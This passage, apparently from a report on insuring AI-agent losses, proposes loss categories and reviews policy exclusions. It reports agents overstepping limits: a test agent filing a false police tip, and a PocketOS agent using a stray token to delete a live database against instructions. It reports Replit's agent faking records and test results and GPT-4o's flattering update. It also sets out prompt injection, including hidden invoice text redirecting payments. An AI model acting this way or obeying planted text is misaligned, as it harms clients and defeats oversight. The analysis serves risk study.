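Anthropic then looked for milder cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups: running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around a tool's limits. Some cases involved US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts searched, so nobody can calculate a frequency from it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring works.

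On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had the model inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and on this page it filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

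In this case, the problem began with the goal the agent was given. A conventional test script would have submitted only what a programmer had written, and an employee asked to practise on random websites would know to leave a murder inquiry alone. Anthropic's task description apparently did not rule out submitting a tip to one. The recipient's own spam filter caught the tip, but it would not have helped if the tip had been more convincing.

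Later findings show that Anthropic's tests also produced 20 visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department had processed none of them when they came to light. The October cases prompted a White House mandate on AI reporting (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). If such reports become public, they could fill some gaps in incident data.

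### Prompt injection

Unlike the earlier examples, prompt injection involves an outside attacker directing the agent. A language model receives both its deployer's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If a customer emails the shop and tells the agent that a manager has already approved a full refund, the agent may treat this as an order. The attacker doesn't need a password to break in, because the agent already has permission to pay.

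A planted instruction can affect every agent that reads it, whereas a fraudster who deceives employees in a similar way usually has to work on one person at a time. This nearly happened on a large scale at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026 and had more than 770,000 active agents within days. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz then found an exposed database key on the site. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and rewrite the posts that agents were reading and acting on. Moltbook went offline briefly to fix the fault.

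The exposed tokens and addresses were a conventional security failure of a kind cyber insurers know well. The power to rewrite the posts was a near miss, since Li reports no attacker who used it. Attackers did use a related method against OpenClaw users. A review of its add-on marketplace found 341 malicious add-ons, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. This method is closer to ordinary malware than an attack on a refund agent through email, because the user installs the harmful add-on, whereas the refund agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

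Prompt injection also complicates scoring an agent's actions by risk. An agent can pick up a planted instruction while reading data and then make a payment because of it. An insurer that reviews only the payment will see an agent using its normal permissions. Xu and colleagues' method misses this risk because it multiplies each action's score by how hard the action is to undo, and so treats an action that only reads data as unable to produce a claim. That is reasonable when the agent itself is the only source of error.

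### Errors that look right

Because a language model's wrong answer can read just like a right one, the loss may grow until somebody checks.

One well-documented example from 2025 is a report that the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the country's employment department under a contract worth A$440,000 (about US$290,000). After the department published the report, a University of Sydney researcher noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. Because the model only helped with drafting, people at both Deloitte and the department could have caught the errors. When an agent sends its own work to a client, people have fewer chances to catch errors.

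Agents can also falsify the evidence that people would use to check them. Lemkin reported that, before deleting the database, Replit's agent had made faulty software appear to work by inventing records and misreporting test results.

The severity of a loss depends partly on how long the error goes undiscovered. If the shop's agent overcharges 20 customers a day by $50 each, the customers have lost $1,000 after one day and $90,000 after 90. The insurer's cost also depends on how the policy counts claims. With a $5,000 deductible on each claim, the insurer pays nothing if the 1,800 overcharges are separate claims, and $85,000 if they are a single claim.

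### Why teams of agents may check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that having more agents check the work is a sufficient remedy on its own. The paper compares a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

In the main experiment, the agents built software that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to treat at least 27 people, and the average cost would be $1,445 even if they discharged the other 73.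 The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and they ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

Teams of agents caught fewer cases than single agents on all five Anthropic models. The gap was 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview, 36 on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for these behaviors.

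The statistical evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The researchers observed the checking rather than assigning it at random, so something else about a run may have affected both the checking and the result. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its findings with quotations. In a second experiment, on a news recommender, teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

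Having programmers review each other's work, adding dedicated reviewers, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety all failed to close the gap reliably. Dedicated reviewers fell short even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most dependable fix was to write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis experiment, this also held up in the worst tenth of runs, which matter most for large claims. In the recommender experiment, it left the team 8 points short on Opus 4.6.

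All the models came from one developer, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and money, which many business tasks do not. Still, an underwriter should not give the shop a discount just because a second agent reviews the first. It would be better to ask whether any agent or employee is responsible for checking the whole refund process and has the power to stop it.

### Changes after a model update

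The sepsis results also changed considerably when one model replaced another. A team design that was almost harmless on Sonnet 4.6 missed many more cases than a single agent when both ran on Opus 4.6. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview went from the largest gap to the smallest, so a deployer could not have predicted the effect from the model's general ability.

Sometimes a model's behavior changes because the provider updates it, even though the deployer does nothing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

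That episode involved a chatbot and caused no known financial loss. The same shift in a refund agent could lead it to approve more doubtful requests. Ordinary software also breaks after updates, but usually in a function that somebody can test. A shop that told its insurer in January which model it used and how the agent performed in tests may be running something quite different by April without having changed any of its own code.

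### Harm, near misses and laboratory findings

An insurer that counted all these events equally would badly misjudge the risk, because people lost data or money in some of them, while the others could have caused such losses but didn't.

| Event | What happened | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that occurred** | | |
| Replit deletion | Live database wiped, later restored | No figure |
| OpenClaw inbox | Emails deleted | No figure |
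| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tests | Attacks on real companies | No figure |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Real people and organisations affected | No figure |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | More than 9,000 installations compromised | No figure |
| Deloitte report | False references delivered to a client | Final instalment of an A$440,000 contract |
| **Near misses** | | |
| Philadelphia tip | Spam filter caught it | None reported |
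| Visa applications | Found before processing | None reported |
| Moltbook posts | Outsiders could have redirected agents | None reported |
| GPT-4o update | Withdrawal began after three days | None reported |
| **Laboratory finding** | | |
| Agent teams | Less checking than by single agents | Not applicable |

No public report connects any of these events to an insurance claim, perhaps partly because of who suffered the losses. Lemkin and Yue lost their own data, and the developers found most of the test incidents themselves and contacted the victims directly. A business whose agent harms a paying customer is more likely to end up with a claim, but it has less reason than an AI developer to publish what went wrong. The only entry with a known cost involved a drafting tool rather than an agent, just as the Air Canada case involved a chatbot.

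## The loss categories insurers would need to define

Claims handlers will have to assign each claim involving an AI agent to a loss category. The insurer will be able to learn from its early losses if the categories suit the risk, but may otherwise have to start again with new ones.

### What makes a category usable

Claims handlers should be able to identify each loss category after an event and distinguish it from the others. They should also be able to keep using the category when models change, count its occurrences relative to exposure, and link it to a financial loss.

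Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, point out that outsiders can nearly always identify the goal of an AI system that failed, and often its technology, but seldom know exactly why it failed and have to infer the technical cause. A claims handler sees more than the public does but still can't look inside the model. Payment records show whether an agent paid more than its limit, but no business record shows whether it "pursued the wrong objective". The model's written reasoning may help, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, warn that it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

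To test whether categories are distinct, an insurer can give two handlers the same 100 files and compare their codes. Some matches are luck, so statisticians correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A catch-all loss category makes claims handlers look consistent when they are hardly distinguishing between losses. Suppose two handlers sort the same 100 files into seven codes and agree on 70. If they use the codes equally often, they would agree by chance on about 14% of files, and their agreement score, corrected for chance, is about 0.65, where 1 is perfect. If both put 80% of files under one vague code and spread the rest evenly, chance agreement rises to about 65% and the score falls to 0.15.

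A category also has to stay useful as technology changes. Ezell and colleagues mention that some models complied with forbidden requests when users rewrote them in a computer encoding called base-64. A category for "encoded requests" would be little use once developers had fixed that weakness, but "manipulation through content the agent reads" would still apply if attackers moved from hidden text to images or voice messages.

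Insurers can easily calculate a rate for some events. If six of an agent's two million payments are wrongful, the rate is three per million, and both numbers are in the deployer's bank records. Insurers can't calculate a rate for lost customer trust, because nobody can count the occasions on which a firm might have lost it. It is also difficult to document that loss in dollars.

### Where the published schemes fall short

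Several researchers have proposed ways to classify AI failures, mostly for purposes other than coding claims. Trout and colleagues use four types:

- reliability failures, where an agent performs inconsistently on similar tasks;
- alignment failures, where it pursues something its developer or customer did not intend;
- security vulnerabilities, which its tools and autonomy open to attackers;
- multi-agent failures, which emerge when agents interact.

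One classification scheme puts the Replit database deletion under alignment. A claims handler could just as easily choose reliability, if the agent usually respected a code freeze, or security, which in that scheme includes badly set tool permissions. The right choice depends on why the model deleted the database, and the claim file may not show that. The distinction is more useful to engineers than to insurers, because engineers would fix each problem differently.

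Trout and colleagues leave out "capability failures", meaning failures at tasks an agent can't do, because they expect nobody to deploy an agent for such tasks. That is too optimistic for a claims system, since a deployer may not discover what its agent can't do until after losing money.

Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme for investigators and modelled it on aviation accident analysis. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training data, the developer's standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

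The main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft then fixed the flaw. It had causes in all three groups: Copilot's filters missed the instructions, Copilot could read the inbox that held them, and the model followed them. Investigators want to know every cause because each suggests a different repair, but an insurer that counted each cause as a separate loss would count EchoLeak three times.

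Other schemes mix causes with harms. Zhu comes closest to what a claims department needs, with codes for operational failures, prompt injection, autonomous decision errors, model-performance failures and supplier outages. But "autonomous decision error" could cover most of what agents do wrong. Zhu also suggests assigning each claim to a policy by its primary cause, but one branch is bodily injury and property damage, which are harms. If a warehouse robot hits a worker after reading a planted instruction, the claim fits two branches.

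Jia and colleagues divide the business risks of generative AI into seven groups, from operational problems to workforce and environmental concerns. They put malicious attacks under operational risk and AI-driven cyberattacks under cybersecurity, so one attack could fit both. This overlap would make a claims database unreliable, though it does little harm in a survey of business concerns.

VERIS, the coding system behind VCDB, avoids much of this confusion because it has separate fields for what happened and what it damaged. An incident can have several entries in each, as the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) explains.

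VERIS classifies actors as external, internal or partner, and has no entry for an AI agent. The Replit agent might count as a partner because a supplier made it, or as internal because it worked with the customer's access. Its action might count as "error", which includes malfunctions, or as "misuse", which covers trusted parties who use their privileges for an unintended purpose. Two careful claims handlers could therefore disagree on both the actor and the action.

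### Why cause and harm need separate codes

The incident record that Trout and colleagues propose also separates causes from harms, with one field for root causes and another for ten types of harm, including bodily injury, privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss. They leave a matching list of causes to a future paper.

Insurers would need to define causes and harms separately because the frequency of claims depends mainly on the cause and their severity mainly on the harm. Suppose planted instructions produce 0.4 claims a year per 100 agents. Of these, 80% are thefts averaging $50,000 and 20% are leaks of customer records averaging $500,000. The average claim costs $140,000, so the expected loss is 0.004 × $140,000, or $560 per agent a year.

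A filter that stops half the planted instructions reduces this cost to $280. Removing the agent's access to customer records prevents the leaks and reduces the cost to $160. An insurer needs to record both the cause and the harm, because harm codes alone would not show which thefts and leaks a filter could have stopped, and cause codes alone would not show that leaks accounted for 71% of the cost. Recording both also lets the insurer take the $500,000 from its cyber claims while it waits for enough agent claims to estimate the 0.4.

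### Seven causes

The table provisionally combines these schemes. No insurer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on real claims files. Insurers would record the type of harm in a separate field.

| Cause | Trigger | Loss measured | Nearest existing insurance | Disputed boundary | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action within granted permissions | The agent does something its permissions allow and nobody has forbidden, and it causes harm | Cost of undoing the action, plus compensation | Technology E&O | Wrong act, or reasonable act with a bad result? | Permissions; number of actions that change records |
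| Unauthorised commitment or payment | The agent pays or promises something the deployer had not authorised | Amount paid or cost of the promise, less recoveries | Crime for payments; E&O for promises | Does access to a payment tool amount to authority to pay? | Authority limits; payee; number and value of payments |
| Action against an instruction or restriction | The agent takes some other action that an instruction or technical limit prohibited | Restoring data, lost income, clients' claims | Technology E&O; sometimes cyber | Was the instruction clear and still in force? | Instruction and date; technical limits; number of restricted tasks |
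| Manipulation through content the agent reads | The agent follows an instruction that someone planted in its material | Stolen money; cost of exposed data | Cyber or crime | Planted instruction, or ordinary false information? | Original document; number of outside documents read |
| Gradual or unnoticed performance failure | The error rate passes an agreed level before anyone notices | All losses from the first excess error to discovery | Technology E&O; performance warranty | When did it start, and is it one claim or many? | Regular test results; dates; number of tasks |
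| Harmful interaction between agents | Agents that each follow their own rules cause harm together | Combined loss and each owner's share | Technology E&O, though the fit is poor | One agent's error, or the combination? | Messages between agents; owners; number of exchanges |
| Failure of a shared upstream model | A provider's fault, update or outage causes harm at the firms that use its model | Lost income and claims, per policyholder and in total | Cyber cover for suppliers' outages; the provider's E&O | Provider's fault, or deployer's failure to test? | Model version; time of change; number of policyholders using it |

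Almost every agent loss involves some permission, so a claims handler should use "harmful action within granted permissions" only when no other category fits. The loss from the refund agent that paid 400 customers without looking at their photographs belongs there if the shop had never made photographs a condition of a refund. If the shop had, the refunds were unauthorised payments, because that category covers any payment that breaks a stated rule. "Action against an instruction" covers everything else an agent was told not to do.

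An AI agent's technical access can allow an action that its instructions forbid. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. By the founder's account, a coding agent ran into a login problem in a test system, searched the code for a way around it and found an access token meant for other work. It used the token to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds, despite instructions to leave the live system alone.

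The token allowed the deletion even though the instructions prohibited it. Leung and colleagues give PocketOS zero out of three for control, because they do not count a written ban as a boundary if the agent can still carry out the banned action. The ban is still enough to code the cause as an action against an instruction. A separate field should record whether anything enforced the ban, since agents may ignore written instructions far more often than they bypass technical limits.

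Manipulation has a different boundary problem, because ordinary fraud can also deceive agents. A fake invoice that is normal except for the thief's bank details might fool an employee just as well, so an agent's payment of it is unauthorised but isn't manipulation in this sense. Leung and colleagues also distinguish between attackers' uses of AI. Their scheme includes a faked voice that deceives the insured firm's AI customer-service agent, but excludes the same voice on a call to an employee, because none of the firm's AI systems played a part in the loss.

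The boundary between failures at upstream model providers and other failures may affect payment the most. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from provider failures for now. Zhu drafts a clause that instead covers losses from named outside models, after a waiting period and up to a lower limit. Under the exclusion, the code a claims handler assigns could determine whether the insurer pays in full or not at all. Choosing the code from a single file is hard, because a faulty update looks like an isolated problem until someone compares the claim with those from other customers.

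Gradual failure is easier to define if the policy specifies a measure in advance. Zhu describes performance warranties, which pay when a measure such as a fraud detector's accuracy falls below an agreed level during a set period. Without such a level, the two sides can argue about how many errors are normal.

Interaction between agents is the weakest of the seven loss categories. Trout and colleagues illustrate it with a study in which two agents each correctly recognised the same scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. To prove that a business loss arose this way, a claims handler would need to know what each agent would have done alone. Insurers could reasonably include this category at first and merge it into another if hardly anyone uses it.

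### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays suppliers and may send up to $250,000 without a person's approval. A thief emails an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the payment to a new account today. No employee sees the instruction, but the agent reads it and transfers $200,000 to the thief.

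This loss could reasonably fit three categories. It looks like a harmful action within granted permissions, because the agent had valid payment rights and stayed under its limit. It is also an unauthorised payment, because the shop had never agreed to pay this person, and manipulation, because planted text led the agent to choose the account. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority for a purpose its owner never intended.

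How an insurer records claims that fit all three categories has a large effect on its statistics. If it has 30 such claims in 10,000 agent-years and its handlers assign 10 to each category, manipulation appears to happen at a rate of 0.1% a year instead of 0.3%. If they enter every claim under all three and add up the totals, $6 million of losses is counted as $18 million.

A rule for primary and contributing causes avoids both errors:

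1. Use the trace to list what happened, in order.
2. Find the earliest departure from normal operation that matches one of the seven triggers and without which the loss would not have happened. This is the primary cause.
3. Record any other matching cause as contributing if it played a substantial part. Leung and colleagues use a similar test to decide whether an AI system's role in a loss was big enough to count.
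4. Count claims and dollars under the primary cause only.

In the shop's case, the earliest departure was the arrival of the hidden text. Without it, the agent would have had no reason to use the new account. The primary cause is therefore manipulation, and unauthorised payment is a contributing cause. The agent's permission was not a departure, because every proper payment also relied on it, so the handler records the $250,000 limit in the permissions field.

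The harm is stolen money, and the loss is first-party because the shop lost its own funds. If the bank recovers $50,000, the measured loss is $150,000. If the agent had belonged to an accounting firm and used a client's money, the cause codes would be the same, but the loss would be third-party.

The rule only works if someone has kept the evidence. If the shop has a payment record but has deleted the email, the handler sees a valid transfer to an unfamiliar account and will probably classify it as an unauthorised payment. Missing records therefore make manipulation look rarer than it is. An "unknown" code would reduce this bias, because handlers could use it when the records don't show what led to the payment. Handlers also need to know the order of events, which VERIS does not capture. Verizon, which maintains VERIS, is considering adding it in version 2.0.

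Classification is harder if the thief sends the same invoice to 400 firms whose agents run on one model, and all of them pay. The planted text is still the earliest departure in each file, so manipulation remains the primary cause, and the model's weakness is a contributing cause at every firm. Unless the insurer gives all 400 claims a common event number, its records will list them as unrelated thefts.

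### Are these only new names for old losses?

An experienced underwriter might say that insurers already have all the loss categories they need, because the invoice is payment fraud, the PocketOS deletion is a technology error, and the refund agent did what a careless clerk does. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this view, since it treats only the dependence of many firms on a few underlying models as a new problem for insurability.

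Insurers can keep their existing codes for harms, since stolen money, exposed records and lost data are familiar from the VCDB incidents that Xu and colleagues matched to their list. They can also keep existing categories for some causes. If an agent quotes a customer the wrong price and the shop has to honour it, an insurer loses little by treating this as an ordinary professional mistake, provided it records that an agent gave the quote.

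Existing loss categories fail where they combine losses that need different precautions. The "social" category in VERIS covers deception that exploits people. Training staff to recognise suspicious invoices reduces that kind of fraud, but it would not stop an AI agent from following instructions hidden in white text that no employee can see. If an insurer files both under payment fraud, it can't tell whether the business needs a training course or a filter. A mistake by one bookkeeper and a faulty update that reaches a thousand agents also need different precautions, even if both are recorded as professional errors.

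A better argument against new categories is that they divide data that is already scarce. Under the credibility formula, the insurer with 12 agent claims could give its own experience a weight of about 0.11. If it divided those claims equally among seven causes, each cause would have fewer than two claims and a weight of about 0.04. Seven separate frequencies would be nearly useless for setting prices in the early years.

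That is a reason to combine the categories when calculating a premium, but claims handlers can still record them separately. A claim can stay under crime in the insurer's accounts and have "manipulation" as a second code. An actuary can merge seven codes into two in an afternoon, but splitting one old code into seven requires reopening every file, and the traces may be gone by then.

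## What current insurance policies cover and exclude

Most policies that businesses now hold do not mention AI agents. When an agent causes a loss, whether the policy covers it depends on wording that insurers wrote with hackers, careless employees or faulty products in mind. Trout and colleagues believe that the vast majority of the risk from agents falls under this silent cover, which insurers have not priced.

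### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers had a similar problem with malware. In June 2017 NotPetya, a program that destroyed data, spread through company networks around the world. Some of the companies claimed under property policies, which insurers had not designed for cyberattacks. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that an exclusion for warlike acts did not apply to the drug company Merck's losses. Leung and colleagues recount that NotPetya drew attention to "silent cyber", cyber losses that fall under policies not designed for them.

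The UK's insurance regulator asked insurers in January 2019 for plans to reduce this unintended exposure, according to a timeline by the broker Marsh. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, then required insurers to state whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that the rule would apply first to property policies starting on or after January 1, 2020. Lloyd's extended it to other kinds of insurance in stages until July 2021.

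In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees insurers repeating this pattern with AI, but faster. This time, no regulator has forced the choice. Trout and colleagues recommend that the UK regulator or Lloyd's set a date for ending silent AI cover, but for now each insurer decides whether to add wording and what it should be.

AI's role in a loss is also harder to separate from other causes than malware's was. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a safety label, edits the draft and prints it, and a customer is later hurt. The chatbot may have caused the injury or may only have been incidental to it. Leung and colleagues consider this the main difference between silent AI cover and silent cyber cover.

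Underwriters may not realise how much of this risk they already hold. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is weak evidence at best.

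### One deletion under several policies

Suppose a company runs an online booking system for hotels. The company asks an AI agent to remove duplicate records and gives the agent a login that can delete data. The agent deletes all of one hotel's reservations and their backup. The hotel claims $250,000 for lost bookings and rebuilding its records, and the company spends $30,000 finding out what happened.

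A claim on the company's cyber insurance could fail because, according to Claims Journal, most cyber policies require a "security event", such as a break-in or an employee's theft of data. The insurer could argue that the agent's login was valid, so there was no "unauthorised access". The company could reply that it had authorised the agent only to remove duplicates. This reply is stronger if the policy also covers unauthorised *use* of a system, because an agent can misuse valid access.

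Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, but they usually pay only for the policyholder's own costs and lost income. Such a policy might pay the $30,000 but not the hotel's claim. The law firm Jones Day (2026) likewise suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when a platform that relies on AI fails.

The company would have a better cyber claim if a planted instruction had caused the deletion, because an outsider would have been involved. But Leung and colleagues leave open whether manipulating a language model counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. They expect most such claims to stay with cyber insurers, who have taken on new kinds of attack before, including ransomware.

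The general liability insurer has an easier case for refusing the claim. The standard US policy covers "property damage", defined as physical injury to tangible property or loss of its use, and does not count electronic data as tangible property. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client note from the law firm Shumaker, lists two more arguments an insurer might make. One is that the harm was not an accident, or "occurrence", because the company deployed the AI intentionally. That seems weak here, since the company meant to delete duplicates, not live reservations. The other is that the policy excludes professional services, which is more plausible because the company was running a system for a paying client.

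The same fact helps the company under its technology E&O policy, which fits the hotel's claim best because the hotel lost money through a mistake in a technology service. The insurer would check whether maintaining the booking system falls within the "professional service" that the policy describes, and it probably does. With a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would then pay $225,000. The online shop would be worse off if its agent deleted customers' loyalty points, because those customers bought goods, not a technology service. The shop may not even have an E&O policy.

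Crime insurance would not help the booking company, because nobody stole anything. Directors' and officers' insurance would matter only if someone sued the company's managers, for instance over how they supervised the agent.

Now suppose the records belonged to a clinic and a patient was harmed because a doctor could not see an allergy warning. Software companies buy technology E&O mainly against financial losses, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points to the bodily injury exclusion in such policies. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but insurers are now adding AI exclusions to it. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this problem "gap risk", meaning that several insurers each narrow their own policy and no remaining policy covers the whole loss.

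### The standard generative AI exclusion

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional endorsements, which are pages that change a policy's terms. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a US association of insurance agents, describes what each removes:

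- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copying in advertisements.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

The exclusions are very short. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, excludes coverage for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any machine-based system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The Insurance Services Office uses the same definition in CG 35 08, and the law firm Cohen Seglias quotes it from CG 40 47.

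An AI agent built on a language model almost certainly meets this definition. The definition depends on what the system can create, so it does not matter that the agent caused harm by deleting a file or moving a robot. A policyholder could still argue that the injury arose from the agent's action and not from generative AI itself. A model that only scores job applicants might fall outside the definition because it creates no content, although an insurer could call the score a "response".

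As worded, the exclusion can also apply when the policyholder did not use the AI. If an advertising agency copies a rival's slogan with a chatbot's help and its client runs the advertisement, the client's insurer could rely on the exclusion even if the client did not know about the chatbot.

The scope of an AI exclusion depends heavily on the phrase "arising out of". Shumaker warns that the phrase often covers more than business people expect, because AI need not be the only cause of the harm. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If someone later makes a claim over that job, the insurer may try to apply the exclusion. Courts decide how closely AI must be connected to the injury, and US courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions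 in the policyholder's favour.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only when the insured business is the one using it.

The ISO endorsements make little difference in the case of the deleted hotel reservations, because general liability insurance would probably not have paid anyway. They matter much more in the cases of the clinic's patient and a worker hit by a warehouse robot.

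### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for its directors' and officers', errors and omissions (E&O), and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). The exclusion extends to use "by any person or entity" (Big "I").

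Berkley's exclusion also applies to statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders. The exclusion's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system" and is not limited to systems that generate content, so it would probably include the applicant-scoring model that might escape the ISO wording. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that a company could also lose cover for failing to notice that a supplier's work came from AI.

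If the booking company's E&O policy contained this exclusion, the company would lose its best chance of recovering the hotel's $250,000. The word "alleged" might also let an insurer refuse to pay for lawyers as soon as the hotel blamed an agent, even if a faulty script turned out to have deleted the data.

### How widely insurers use the exclusions

In most US states, insurers file policy forms with a regulator before or soon after they start to use them. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace for contractors, searched these filings and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and 3,955 were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Filings peaked at 413 in February.

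These figures show that many insurers want the option to exclude AI, but not how many policies exclude it. An insurer that files one form in 30 states can account for 30 records, and it may attach the form to every policy or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

State regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. His forecast deserves more caution because his company sells a replacement for the cover that the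 exclusions remove.

No leading court case has yet tested the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal this in July, and Lyons still described such disputes as a future prospect in December. McMullin expects the first disputes to concern E&O and directors' and officers' policies. Barnes & Thornburg discuss a recent Delaware ruling on insurance for claims about children's exposure to Meta's platforms, but the ruling did not interpret an AI exclusion.

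Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to an August 2026 Claims Journal report based on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for cases where a single model fails at many companies.

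Fenwick also considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But the clarifications it describes mainly confirm cover for familiar attacks that use AI, such as fraud with a faked voice. They do little for the booking company, whose own agent deleted the data without any attack. Insurers can also narrow a policy without a visible AI exclusion. Fenwick warns that they may change a definition or an application question, and that the policyholder may notice only when it makes a claim.

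### The dispute over excluding AI

An insurer whose liability policies don't mention AI may take on more risk each time a customer starts using an agent. Suppose it has 10,000 general liability policies at $1,500 each and expects to keep 5% of the $15 million in premiums, or $750,000, as profit. If 2,000 customers start using agents, and this adds $400 to each customer's expected annual loss, the insurer's expected costs rise by $800,000, which is more than its expected profit, while its premiums stay the same. An exclusion would remove that added cost and let the insurer sell AI cover separately, at a price that reflects how each customer uses agents.

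Lam argues that exclusions can keep insurance available, because an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Lyons warns that an AI system can repeat the same error many times. For example, a badly adjusted AI inspection camera on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices, and each may lead to a claim.

Growing litigation gives insurers another reason, though not one specific to agents. AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Patent, copyright and privacy claims made up about a third of them. McMullin says that most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, discrimination and what companies tell investors.

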